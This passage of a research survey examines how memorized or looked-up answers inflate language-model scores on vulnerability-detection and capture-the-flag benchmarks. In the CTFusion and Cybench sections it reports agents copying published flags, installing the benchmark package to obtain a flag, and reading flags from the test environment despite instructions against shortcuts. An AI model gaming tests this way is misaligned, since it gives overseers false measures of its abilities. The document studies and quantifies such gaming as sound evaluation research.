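Tests on private code don't depend on when a vulnerability was published. *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025) compares 100 known vulnerabilities in public Java projects with 35 in Teamscale, a commercial code-quality tool with more than 1.7 million lines of code. Teamscale's maker, CQSE, has never published these 35 flaws as CVEs. Several of the researchers work at CQSE.

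Each of five models received the files that developers had changed to fix a flaw and had to list the vulnerable methods. A reported vulnerability counted as correct only if it included at least one method from the real fix. Average precision, the share of reported vulnerabilities that were correct, was 56% on the public code and 34% on Teamscale. The drop was statistically significant for four of the five models. F1 was also about 20 points lower on Teamscale.

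The study also split the public vulnerabilities by the year of the CVE, with 81 from before 2023 and 19 from 2023 or later. These are the F1 scores, as percentages:

| Model | Stated cutoff | All public | Teamscale | Public, before 2023 | Public, 2023 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 71 | 51 | 74 | 56 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 65 | 40 | 70 | 44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 51 | 32 | 52 | 47 |
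| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 57 | 28 | 59 | 48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 51 | 35 | 52 | 46 |

Dozono and colleagues consider the gap between results on public and private code strong evidence of inflated scores. The gap is large and consistent, but with only one private system, nobody can tell how much of it comes from memorized answers. All 35 private flaws are in code that shares one design and one team's habits. If Teamscale's internal framework is hard to follow, every model will do badly on it for reasons unrelated to CVEs. The researchers acknowledge that the system could be an outlier.

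Familiarity with a project is also different from memory of its vulnerabilities. A model trained on a popular library learns what the library's methods do and how other programs call them. That knowledge could help it find an unreported flaw, and would be just as useful to a security team working on the library. A test on new vulnerabilities in the same public projects would keep this advantage and remove only the memorized answers.

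The types of flaw differ too. Access-control flaws make up 71% of the private set and 46% of the public one. Dozono and colleagues counted path traversal as access control, and all 46 public examples are path traversal. The private flaws had no CWE numbers, and their access-control category could include other kinds of flaw, such as missing permission checks. A model can't find a missing permission check without knowing which users the application is supposed to let in.

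The average F1 drop was 27 points for access control flaws and 16 for injection flaws, in which an attacker gets a program to treat input as code or commands. GPT-4o's F1 was slightly higher on private injection flaws (67%) than on public ones (63%), though there were only ten private ones. If general familiarity with public code explained the whole gap, GPT-4o should have scored lower on the private injection flaws too.

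The researchers call the comparison by date inconclusive. All five models did worse on CVEs from 2023 or later, but the drop was significant only for GPT-4o's recall (the share of flaws it found) and for o3-mini's recall and F1. The 2023 split also comes too early to separate CVEs the models could have seen in training from those they couldn't. Only one of the 19 later CVEs dates from 2024, so both Claude models could have seen the other 18. If the 2023 CVEs were spread evenly over the year, about 14 would also predate the October cutoff of the two OpenAI models.

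That leaves about five CVEs that GPT-4o and o3-mini could not have seen. GPT-4o found 80% of the earlier flaws and 58% of the later ones, while o3-mini found 73% and 47%. If a lack of memorization were the only cause of these drops, each model would have to miss all five. That seems unlikely, since they found 57% and 46% of the private flaws. Harder vulnerabilities or chance probably caused at least part of the drop.

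### Vulnerabilities newer than the model

Some benchmarks use only vulnerabilities that should be newer than the model's training data. *N-Day-Bench*, which the developer mufeedvh described in April 2026, collects new cases from GitHub's security advisories every month. It restores each project to its last commit before the fix. One agent writes an answer key from the advisory, the model being tested explores the code through a command line, and a third agent grades the model's report.

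According to the news site AI Beat, the 13 April run scanned 1,000 advisories and accepted 47. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the five models, at 83.9, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 68.5. Every task used vulnerable code, so the scores don't measure how often a model raises false alarms.

The grading may also be unreliable. A user who replied to mufeedvh on Hacker News, a technology forum, read the logs for one case in which neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Opus 4.6 found the file named in the prompt. GPT-5.4 failed, but Claude passed with the grade "excellent". Testing models on new vulnerabilities is little help if the grader rewards answers that they didn't get from the code.

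These scores estimate what the models can do without having seen the answers. They don't show how much memorization inflates scores, because there are no scores on older cases for comparison. The monthly collection could eventually provide them. A model trained on data up to the summer of 2026 could be tested on old cases from April and new ones from November, both chosen by the same selection process. Testing GPT-5.4 on both months as well would show whether the cases themselves had become harder.

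*ZeroDayBench* tests whether agents can find and patch 22 new critical vulnerabilities in open-source projects. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet solve the tasks on their own. That result has the same limitation, since the tasks may be harder than those in benchmarks of known CVEs. Xiong and Zhang's check on 50 warnings from after the cutoff, described earlier, also had no matching set of older warnings.

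DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. For its final in 2025, experts wrote 63 vulnerabilities by hand and put them into real open-source projects. No advisory, patch or discussion of these flaws existed beforehand, so the systems could not have memorized the answers. Like *SEC-bench*, the contest relied on runtime checks that detect illegal memory accesses.

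A model that has memorized the original source file might still detect an inserted flaw, such as a removed length check, by comparing the two versions. With a natural bug, the flawed version was usually public for years, so the model has no correct original to compare it with. Writing new flaws into well-known code therefore prevents recall of the fix but may make the flaws easier to find. Placing them in private or newly written code would avoid this problem.

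Each kind of test loses its protection against memorized or looked-up answers at a different time. N-Day-Bench's cases are public before the benchmark adopts them, so an agent with web access could look up the answer on the first day. Without web access, the protection lasts until a model's training data extends past the disclosure. According to dates listed by Zibaeirad and Vieira, GPT-4.1-mini came out ten months after its training cutoff, and Qwen3 4B a few months after its cutoff. With similar delays, models trained on the April 2026 cases would start to appear between the second half of 2026 and early 2027. The benchmark also publishes its logs, which can put worked answers into later training data.

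The handwritten vulnerabilities were safe from memorization as long as the organisers kept them secret, which is also how live CTF contests protect their challenges. Once the flaws or their patches are public, any model with a later cutoff may have been trained on them, so they are no better protected than an ordinary CVE. Private vulnerabilities can stay out of training data much longer, but testing a commercial model means sending the code to its vendor. Dozono and colleagues used vendors under contract with CQSE, and the Teamscale set will remain uncontaminated only if those vendors don't train on the test requests.

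## Recall of capture-the-flag solutions

When a CTF contest ends, players publish writeups, and organisers often release the challenge files with their own solutions. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark of 200 challenges from New York University's annual contest, dating from 2017 to 2023. Each challenge has a metadata file with its name, description and correct flag. The test software hides the flag from the model, but anyone who crawls GitHub for training data can collect it.

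### Remembering the flag and remembering the method

A capture-the-flag challenge usually has only one correct flag, whereas a bug can have many correct patches. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a Cybench setup in which the grader checks whether the submission contains the reference flag, ignoring case, and allows three attempts. The grader doesn't check how the agent found the flag, so a model that has memorized it can get full marks without opening the challenge files.

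A model might instead remember the method for solving a challenge. In the NYU challenge "target_practice", a program asks for a number, treats it as a memory address, and runs the code there. One of the program's functions prints the flag, so the solution is to send that function's address. A model that remembers this from a writeup still has to connect to the program and send the address, so its log will look as if it had worked out the solution itself. Changing the flag would stop a model that had memorized only the flag, but this model could still solve the challenge.

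The standard prompt for the NYU benchmark is also a good cue for recall, because it gives the challenge's category, name, points and description, which a writeup might also list at the top of the page.

### Asking for the flag without the challenge

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a completion probe on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, which ask the solver to work out what a compiled program does. Of these, 27 came from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students, and 61 from the NYU benchmark. The models saw only each challenge's description and had to produce the flag, which should be almost impossible without the program.

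Claude Opus 4.7 produced two of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%) and matched seven at least in part (25.9%). GPT-5 also had seven partial matches, and the Codex version of GPT-5.3 had five, but neither produced a complete flag. On the 61 NYU challenges, no model produced a complete flag or had more than two partial matches.

The two complete flags are strong evidence of memorization, but the partial matches are much weaker evidence because they need to share only four consecutive characters with the real flag. Every picoCTF flag begins with the eight characters `picoCTF{`, so any guess in the right format would match if the prefix counted. Benkraouda and colleagues don't say whether they excluded it. They probably did, because partial matches were rare for NYU flags, which also have standard prefixes such as `flag{`.

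Even without the prefix, a model could match four characters by guessing, because flags are often phrases about the challenge with digits in place of some letters. The flag for "target_practice", for example, is a joke about aiming. The study doesn't report how often guessing would produce such a match.

Opus 4.7 solved 25 of the 27 picoCTF challenges as an agent with access to the files. Given only the descriptions, it could recite just two flags, so flag recall probably explains few of those solves, though the files might have helped it remember more.

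Benkraouda and colleagues see another possible sign of recall in how agents solved the picoCTF challenges. Agents disassembled or decompiled the program to make its machine code readable in only 6% of successful runs, compared with 64% on the NYU challenges. But they also describe the picoCTF challenges as mostly easy and supplied with source code, so agents often didn't need to disassemble anything. Agents also built a script or other tool to compute the answer in 71% of the successful runs, which would be unnecessary if they already remembered the flag.

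### Renaming the challenges

The team then took the challenges that each of three models had solved, renamed them or paraphrased their descriptions, and ran the agents again. The programs stayed the same. These are the losses in percentage points:

| Model | picoCTF, renamed | picoCTF, paraphrased | NYU, renamed | NYU, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 | 5 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
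| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 30.0 | 25.0 |

Each loss on picoCTF is about one challenge. The NYU percentages are consistent with losses of two out of 26 challenges for Opus, three and two out of 16 for Codex, and six and five out of 20 for GPT-5.

Benkraouda and colleagues read these losses as reliance on surface cues. However, each model had solved its challenges only once, and some of those solves would have been lucky. If $p_i$ is the probability that an agent solves challenge $i$ in one attempt, the share of its solved challenges that it should solve again is about

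$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

Suppose an agent always solves 10 of 60 challenges, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the rest. It will solve about 20 on its first attempt, about 10 of them by luck. If it tries those 20 again with nothing changed, it will solve about 15. Its solve rate on those 20 therefore falls from 100% to about 75%, the same 25-point drop that GPT-5 had after paraphrasing.

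The study doesn't report a second run on unchanged challenges, which would have measured this effect. It does show that results vary with the prompting strategy. When four models tried the challenges with four strategies, only 72% of the cases solved with at least one strategy were solved with all four.

Chance also explains why the losses were larger on the NYU challenges. Agents can solve easy challenges reliably, so they should lose few solves on picoCTF, while many of their NYU solves may have been lucky. If flag recall explained the losses, they should have been larger on picoCTF, because the only complete flags that any model recited came from there.

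In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) rewrote the code of Python challenges from Cybench and from InterCode, a benchmark built from picoCTF. The 13 agent configurations they tested handled renaming and inserted code well but did worse after combined rewrites and heavier obfuscation. Honarvar and colleagues attribute the drop to a need for more sophisticated tool use, so brittleness is a likelier explanation than the loss of memorized solutions. The rewrites left the method of attack unchanged, so a model that remembered the method could still have used it.

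### Old challenges and live contests

A live contest removes recall of both the flag and the writeup, because neither is public yet. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, entered agents in five contests in July and August 2025 and compared the results with those on 180 of the old NYU challenges. They used three models, each in two agent systems called EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, and allowed three attempts per challenge at about $3 each. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

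| Model and agent | Old challenges solved (of 180) | Live challenges solved (of 176) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, EnIGMA | 35 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1, D-CIPHER | 26 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EnIGMA | 31 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, D-CIPHER | 23 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA | 22 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER | 19 | 9 |
| Average | 14.4% | 6.3% |

All six combinations did better on the old challenges, and all three models had training cutoffs after those challenges were public. The live challenges may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues compared difficulty using the weights that CTFtime, a website that tracks contests, gives to each event. The weights averaged 31.6 for the old contests and 39.6 for the live ones. They call these averages broadly comparable, but the difference could explain part of the gap in performance.

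UIUCTF and SekaiCTF account for the higher average weight. The other three contests had weights of about 24.5, below the old average, and supplied 108 of the 176 live challenges. The published rankings imply that the six combinations solved at least seven challenges in UIUCTF and SekaiCTF, so they had at most 59 solves out of a possible 648 in the other three, or 9.1%, still well below 14.4%.

This makes difficulty less likely to explain the whole gap, but doesn't rule it out. CTFtime bases its weights on participation, results and users' votes, so they describe whole contests rather than individual challenges. Lee and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and say they can't separate difficulty from contamination.

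Lee and colleagues also tried to suppress recall by adding a line to D-CIPHER's prompt that began "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge." When they ran two of the models on the old challenges again, solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They conclude that a significant part of D-CIPHER's success probably came from contamination.

The test is too weak for that conclusion. Nobody knows whether a model can stop using a memory when told to, and the instruction, read literally, also forbids general knowledge of cryptography or programming. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 9 points for the 3.9-point drop. Running both prompts on live challenges would help, because the model couldn't have memorized their solutions, so any drop would have another cause.

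### Looking up a solution

Lee and colleagues also gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, and the agent's success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.59% (68 solves out of 540) to 24.07% (130). They found 71 cases in the logs in which the agent used a published solution, including 63 in which it copied the flag directly. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's own Python package and used it to get the flag.

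The agent's prompt required every plan to begin with a web search, and the example plan for one category suggested researching "techniques and solutions".

These 71 cases are lookups during the test, so they aren't evidence of memorization. CAISI points out that lookup works even on challenges newer than the model, which it can't have memorized.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines results from two separate CTFusion experiments. One of its tables lists 71 "memorization events" and a 29% drop in success after their removal. The 71 cases come from the agent with web search, while the 29% is the relative drop from 49 to 35 solves in the experiment with the added instruction.

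### What a writeup is worth

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gives a rough idea of how much remembering a writeup would help a model. The team assembled 658 old challenges, collected 8,361 writeups from CTFtime and matched the writeups to the challenges by approximate text comparison. Only 150 challenges (23%) had a matching writeup. The team removed the flags from these writeups and added a writeup to the prompt for each challenge that had one, so any gain came from the method, not the flag.

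The last column below assumes that the whole gain came from the 150 challenges with a writeup:

| Model | Solved without writeups | Solved with writeups | Implied gain on the 150 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 46.4% | 45 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.0% | 39.7% | 29 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 30.4% | 33.9% | 15 points |
| Qwen3-Coder | 23.9% | 32.5% | 38 points |
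| Qwen3-32B | 17.2% | 24.3% | 31 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.9% | 21.1% | 36 points |

Zhuo and colleagues highlight a relative gain of up to 64%, which fits the result for the weakest model, Qwen3-14B. On average, the models solved 217 challenges with writeups and 168 without. The difference of 49 is a gain of about 33 points over the 150 challenges.

The experiment gives a rough estimate of how much it helps to remember a writeup perfectly. A model would usually remember only part of a writeup, which would help less. But the models tested may already have remembered some of the writeups, in which case the experiment understates how much the writeups help. Stronger agents would gain less, since they can solve more of the challenges unaided.

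A public solution seems to help a model much less when the model has to remember it. *AICrypto* (2025), a benchmark of cryptography tasks, has 85 CTF challenges with official solutions online and 65 without. Models did no better on the 85, and tended to do worse. If they remembered official solutions well, they should have had a clear advantage there, unless those challenges were much harder. Players may have published writeups for some of the other 65, though, which would weaken the comparison.

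Training on CTF solutions can also improve general skill. Zhuo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 486 successful runs by other models, after removing three challenges that overlapped with the tests. The model's average success rate on three other CTF benchmarks rose from 20.3% to 31.9%. A model that has read thousands of writeups may therefore score higher partly because it has become better at solving CTF challenges, including new ones.

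### Tracing where the flag came from

An agent's logs can reveal recalled solutions when its score does not. According to Benkraouda and colleagues, the EnIGMA paper looked for runs in which the agent submitted the correct flag in a single step or without any analysis. It also tested the agent on challenges newer than the model's cutoff, but as is usual with such tests, the newer challenges might differ in difficulty from the older ones.

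Looking for suspiciously short runs catches only the most obvious recall. An agent that has memorized the method will still run commands, and one that has memorized the flag may inspect a few files before submitting it. A short run can also be legitimate, because a single command that lists the readable text in a program is sometimes enough to solve an easy challenge.

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) used a more detailed method to study 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges. Their software puts each agent's actions in order, finds where the flag first appears, and records whether it came from the target, an outside source or the model's own reasoning. A language model then judges whether the agent had carried out a real attack before that point. Human experts reviewed all 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning.

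The agents recovered 1,056 flags, which divide as follows:

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out an attack first | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out in its reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Found it exposed in the environment | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled it from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked it up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Other or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Counting only flags obtained through an executed attack lowers the models' scores by 17–23%. The experts attributed only nine flags to recall, so very little of that reduction is due to memory.

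One of the nine came from a DeepSeek V4 Pro run on a picoCTF challenge. The agent couldn't reach the server to download the program it needed, and the local files were empty, so the task had in effect become a completion probe. The agent called the challenge "well-known" and gave the correct flag.

This case also suggests that the models had memorized more than nine flags. If the download had worked, the agent might have solved the challenge normally, and nobody would have learned that it knew the flag. The models may also have recalled some of the 115 flags that the experts classed as worked out, and added a plausible derivation.

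Recall of a method is even harder to detect. An agent that remembers a writeup and follows it against the target has carried out a real attack, so Milner and colleagues would count its flag among the 770. Their result is good evidence that agents rarely submit a flag straight from memory, but it doesn't measure how often they rely on remembered writeups.

### Cybench

AI companies often cite Cybench when they report their models' hacking skills. In the study by Milner and colleagues, it had the largest share of flags obtained without an attack or a derivation, at 31.0%. They don't break down each benchmark's figure into exposed, recalled and looked-up flags. In their Cybench example, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target and looked up the flag in the organisers' public repository.

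Estimates of how often agents look up Cybench solutions vary widely. CAISI found that agents had used online flags or walkthroughs to solve the task in at least 0.3% of its logs. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (July 2026) reported a much higher rate in *Every Model Cheats*. They gave 22 models web access and 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, then checked every log for searches for solutions and attempts to read the flag from the test environment. They did this once with no rule against such shortcuts, once with a plain instruction not to use them, and once with a warning that using them would mean automatic failure.

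| Prompt | Tasks passed | Without a shortcut | With a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 210 | 132 | 78 |
| Plain instruction (21 models) | 204 | 174 | 30 |
| Warning of failure | 185 | 174 | 11 |

The two rates measure different things. CAISI counted successful lookups as a share of all logs, while Kouremetis and colleagues counted shortcuts, including attempts to read the flag from the test environment, as a share of passes (78 of 210, or 37%). Kouremetis and colleagues also gave their agents dedicated web search tools.

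The models used a shortcut in 78 passes, but shortcuts raised the scores by less than that because the models could often have solved the tasks anyway. When the warning ruled out shortcuts, the models solved 42 more tasks without one. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks with no rule, 11 of them with a shortcut, and 20 under the plain instruction, none with a shortcut. Similarly, a model that passes a task by recalling a memorized flag or patch might have been able to solve it without doing so.

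There is less evidence about what models have memorized from Cybench. CAISI's logs show that every model it checked, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, tried at least once to guess a flag by combining words or clues from the prompt, and none of the guesses were correct. A model that had memorized many flags should have guessed some correctly, although CAISI's software might not have classed a confidently recalled flag as a guess.

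AI companies' own reports provide little evidence about recall. Kouremetis and colleagues note that Anthropic called Cybench "saturated" in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, with pass rates near 100%, and had calculated those rates without auditing the transcripts.

In the audit, Opus 4.6 solved 17 of the 23 tasks without a shortcut under the strict warning, so looking up answers can't explain most of its success. But the audit has no category for recall, so a flag or method remembered from training would count as solving the task without a shortcut. All 23 tasks come from contests held between 2022 and 2024, long enough ago for their writeups to have reached the training data.

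## From evidence of recall to an estimate of score inflation

Counting recalled answers doesn't show how many points they added to a score, because the model might have solved some of those tasks anyway. Suppose a model recalls something useful about a share $r$ of the items in a test. It succeeds on a fraction $s_1$ of those items, and would have succeeded on a fraction $s_0$ of them without the memory. On all other items its success rate is $u$ either way. The score inflation is the measured score minus the score without memory:

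$$I = \big[r s_1 + (1-r)u\big] - \big[r s_0 + (1-r)u\big] = r\,(s_1 - s_0).$$

The same amount of recall can inflate a score by different amounts. Suppose a model recalls the answers to 25% of the items and gets all of those right. If it would have solved 90% of those items without recall, the inflation is $0.25 \times (1 - 0.9)$, or 2.5 percentage points. If it would have solved only 20% of them, the inflation is $0.25 \times (1 - 0.2)$, or 20 points.

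In practice $s_1$ is often below 1, since the model may remember only part of the answer. It can even be lower than $s_0$ if the memory is misleading, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the wrong CVE for smallvec.

The value of $s_0$ must come from the recalled items themselves, which may be easier or harder than the rest. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. They used two language models trained on the same text, except that one had also seen questions from five benchmarks. The clean model's answers show how the contaminated one would have scored without the leak. They then built 500-question tests from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. In each test, 30% of the questions had leaked, with 64 or 256 copies of each in the contaminated model's training data.

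The contaminated model's score was typically wrong by 0.5 points when the leaked questions were easy and by 29.2 points when they were hard. With $r = 0.3$, an inflation of 29.2 points means $s_1 - s_0$ was about 0.97, so the contaminated model must have answered nearly all the hard questions correctly and the clean model almost none.

A high rate of exposure can therefore coincide with very little score inflation. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta estimated that 52% of Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, was contaminated, with virtually no effect on the score. But that 52% is the share of items with similar text in the training data, and the model may be able to recall far fewer. Such estimates also depend on how much overlap counts as contamination. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared several definitions across 13 benchmarks and seven models,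 and found that the effect on scores may be much larger than developers had reported.

### What each kind of evidence supplies

No single method in the earlier sections measures all three quantities:

| Evidence | What it estimates | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Completion probes | $r$ | Lucky guesses raise it, poor cues lower it |
| Similarity to the developer patch | $r$ | Independent programmers can write the same repair |
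| Membership inference | Exposure, which may far exceed $r$ | Old code can look familiar without having been in the training data |
| Rewritten code | $s_1 - s_0$ on recalled items, or $I$ on the whole test | Brittleness, and memories that survive the rewrite |
| Old and new vulnerabilities | $I$ | Differences in difficulty |

For example, in the *PatchBench* study, 22.0% of the patches that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for SEC-bench closely matched the developers' patches. Suppose all of those were recalled and correct, so that $r = 0.22$ and $s_1 = 1$. The best available stand-in for $s_0$ is the agent's success rate on the transplanted and mutated bugs, where memorized patches no longer fit. That rate was 97.2% when the patch only had to stop the original crash, which gives an inflation of 0.6 points. On the strict test it was 59.2%, which gives 9.0 points.

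Memory can add little to the score under the weak test. Both results are rough, because the agent would have written some of the 22.0% without recall, and the mutated bugs may be easier or harder than the ones it recalled. Without an estimate of $s_0$, we can conclude from the 22.0% only that inflation was at most 22 points.

Estimating inflation from reworded questions requires a clean model for comparison, because rewording can itself make questions harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' accuracy on original and reworded questions from four general benchmarks. On one of them, HellaSwag, rewording made the questions so much harder that even clean models did about 21 points worse. Xiao and Cheng corrected for this by subtracting the clean model's drop from every other model's. The corrected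 drop averaged 18.7 points for models fine-tuned on the original test questions and −1.2 points for two models fine-tuned only on the legitimate training questions. The method missed models that had trained on the reworded questions, whose corrected drop was −9.1 points.

Comparisons of probably seen and probably unseen items have a similar problem. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that easy items are often short and follow a template, so they are more likely to recur online. A model could then do better on familiar items just because they are easier. The paper proposes rating each item's difficulty by how many older or verifiably clean models solve it, then comparing the two groups at equal difficulty. For CVEs, the ratings could come from models trained before the disclosures, if those models can solve some of the tasks.

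### Why dropping the recalled items isn't enough

Leaving recalled items out of a test can still overstate what an agent would score without memory, if those items are harder than the rest. Suppose a test has 100 vulnerabilities and an agent recalls the answers to 30 hard ones, none of which it could otherwise solve. It also solves 42 of the other 70. Its measured score is 72%, and without memory it would be 42%. Leaving out the recalled items gives 42 out of 70, or 60%, which is still 18 points too high.

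The same thing happened in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. When the leaked questions were hard, giving less weight to questions that looked memorized reduced the typical error only from 29.2 to 22.3 points. Replacing the answers to those questions with predictions of what the clean model would have answered reduced it to 15.4 points.

One proposal is for developers to deliberately add a few test items to the training data at known rates, then check how well a membership score identifies them. In the experiments, ten such items were enough to calibrate the score. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model. The membership scores were also close to chance when a question had leaked only once, though a single copy inflated the results very little. Much the same may be true of an obscure CVE.

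### High scores without memory from pretraining

The formula covers only recall. A score can also be too high because of a weak patch test, an answer left in the working folder or a flag found on the web. Duplicates and shortcuts also often raise the scores of vulnerability detectors, which researchers usually fine-tune on labelled functions and test on others from the same dataset.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* checked four common datasets for vulnerable test functions that had an exact copy, ignoring spacing, anywhere in the training set. These made up 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes, 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in CodeXGLUE. DiverseVul had already been deduplicated, but with a method that treated copies with different spacing as different functions.

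Random splitting leaks information in other ways. The repaired version of a function can land in the training set while its vulnerable version lands in the test set. One commit may also fix the same mistake in several functions, which can then be split between the two sets. The team therefore built a new dataset, PrimeVul, without exact copies. They put the oldest commits in the training set and the newest in the test set, and kept functions from the same commit together.

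StarCoder2, fine-tuned on BigVul, had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul's test functions but only 3.09% on PrimeVul's. Duplication can't explain most of this drop, since only about an eighth of BigVul's vulnerable test functions were exact copies. PrimeVul also has more accurate labels and a smaller share of vulnerable functions. Only 2.7% of its test functions are vulnerable, so a detector that always answered "vulnerable" would have an F1 of about 5%. Fine-tuning StarCoder2 on PrimeVul instead raised its F1 to 18.05%, which suggests that part of the drop came from the mismatch between the two datasets.

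Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, found that a detector can score well without any information about how the code works. They trained a simple classifier on the number of times each word occurs in a function, ignoring the order of the words. It had no pretraining, and training and testing it took 30 minutes on a laptop. These are its F1 scores next to the best published ones:

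| Dataset | Best published detector | Word counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 96% | 86% |
| Devign | 68% | 62% |
| DiverseVul | 48% | 11% |

The classifier must have used words that happen to be more common in functions labelled vulnerable. It may also have benefited from BigVul's duplicates, since identical functions have identical word counts. Risse and colleagues note that their result doesn't prove that the published detectors rely on such shortcuts, and word counts weren't enough on DiverseVul.

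They also checked 300 functions labelled vulnerable by hand. Only 151 were vulnerable, and the researchers needed information from outside the function to confirm each one. In CVE-2021-29599, for example, a function divides by its argument `num_splits` and crashes if the value is zero. Whether the value can be zero depends on the function's callers, which the detector isn't given.

This makes a high score on isolated functions suspicious but doesn't identify the cause. A large pretrained model might use the same shortcuts as the word counter, or it might have memorized the CVE, which would supply the missing context.

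Testing on patched code doesn't separate these explanations either. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) tested six leading detectors on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions and found that the detectors' average accuracy was worse than guessing. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in five newer models. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models distinguished vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones well but raised many false alarms on patched versions. A model that remembered only that a function once had a CVE would make the same mistake. A word-count classifier trained on the same data is a useful baseline because it shows how high a score is possible without analysis or memory from pretraining.

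### How the effect depends on the task

The formula also limits how much memory can add to each kind of score. *Beyond True or False* (2026) notes that a yes/no answer reduces the whole analysis to "a single bit". If half the functions in a test are vulnerable, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so $s_1 - s_0$ can't exceed 0.5 for a model that does no worse than guessing. Recalling a quarter of the labels would add at most 12.5 percentage points. The limit is higher for F1 on a dataset like BigVul, where fewer than 5% of functions are vulnerable and guessing gives a very low score.

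Flags and long patches are almost impossible to guess, so recalling the answers to a quarter of such tasks could raise a model's score by as much as 25 percentage points. Longer answers are harder to reproduce from memory, however. If a model reproduces each token correctly with probability 0.99, it completes a 20-token check 82% of the time but a 400-token patch only 2%.

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measures how contamination affects scores on mathematics problems whose solutions the model must write out. The researchers trained small models on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the test. Up to ten copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but at around 100 copies the scores rose sharply. Scores rose less on problems with longer solutions, especially when the models sampled tokens with more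 randomness. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell to almost zero.

Those models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without memory, so nearly all of their score was inflation. A current security agent, by contrast, can compile and test its work, so a partly remembered patch may be enough for it to solve a task. But it can also solve many tasks without memory, which raises $s_0$. Inflation on patching tasks could therefore be small for a very capable agent even if it recalls many patches, as the weak-test estimate for Codex suggests.

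A model cannot recall a vulnerability that nobody has found, so $r$ is zero for such a zero-day. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give this as a main reason for testing Anthropic's model on undiscovered flaws. They write that tests on known vulnerabilities make it hard to distinguish new capabilities from remembered solutions, whereas the discovery of a zero-day "must be genuine".

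Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine by sending it a malformed acknowledgement of network data. The model had very probably seen OpenBSD's source code in training, but not an advisory or patch for this flaw. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

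Zero-day finds are good evidence of skill, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the model missed.

### Variants of old bugs

A variant is a new bug that resembles one already fixed, often in the same project. The new bug isn't in the training data, but recalling the old fix may help a model locate it. Google Project Zero (2024) describes a search for variants by Big Sleep, Google's agent for finding vulnerabilities. Attackers kept exploiting variants of patched flaws, so the team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine, and asked it to look for related problems that might remain.

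Starting from one of these changes, the agent found a flaw in a function that handles queries on generated series of numbers. SQLite uses column number −1 to refer to a row's identifier. The function didn't account for this and could write to memory before the start of an array. The agent triggered the flaw with a one-line query, but 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing did not find it.

The new bug was only loosely related to the change in the prompt, so the agent couldn't have found it by repeating the old fix. But the agent also used what it already knew about SQLite. It often chose the `generate_series` feature for its test queries without first looking up which features were available. The team said the agent seemed to know more about SQLite than they did.

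Big Sleep received the old change in its prompt, but a model that had memorized the change could use it without being given it. If memories of earlier fixes are relevant to a quarter of the variants in a test and raise the success rate on those from 30% to 50%, they add five percentage points to the overall score. The agent still has to find a bug that nobody has described, so it is reasonable to count those points as skill if it will work on the same projects in practice. But a score that includes them would be a misleading estimate of its performance on a company's private code.

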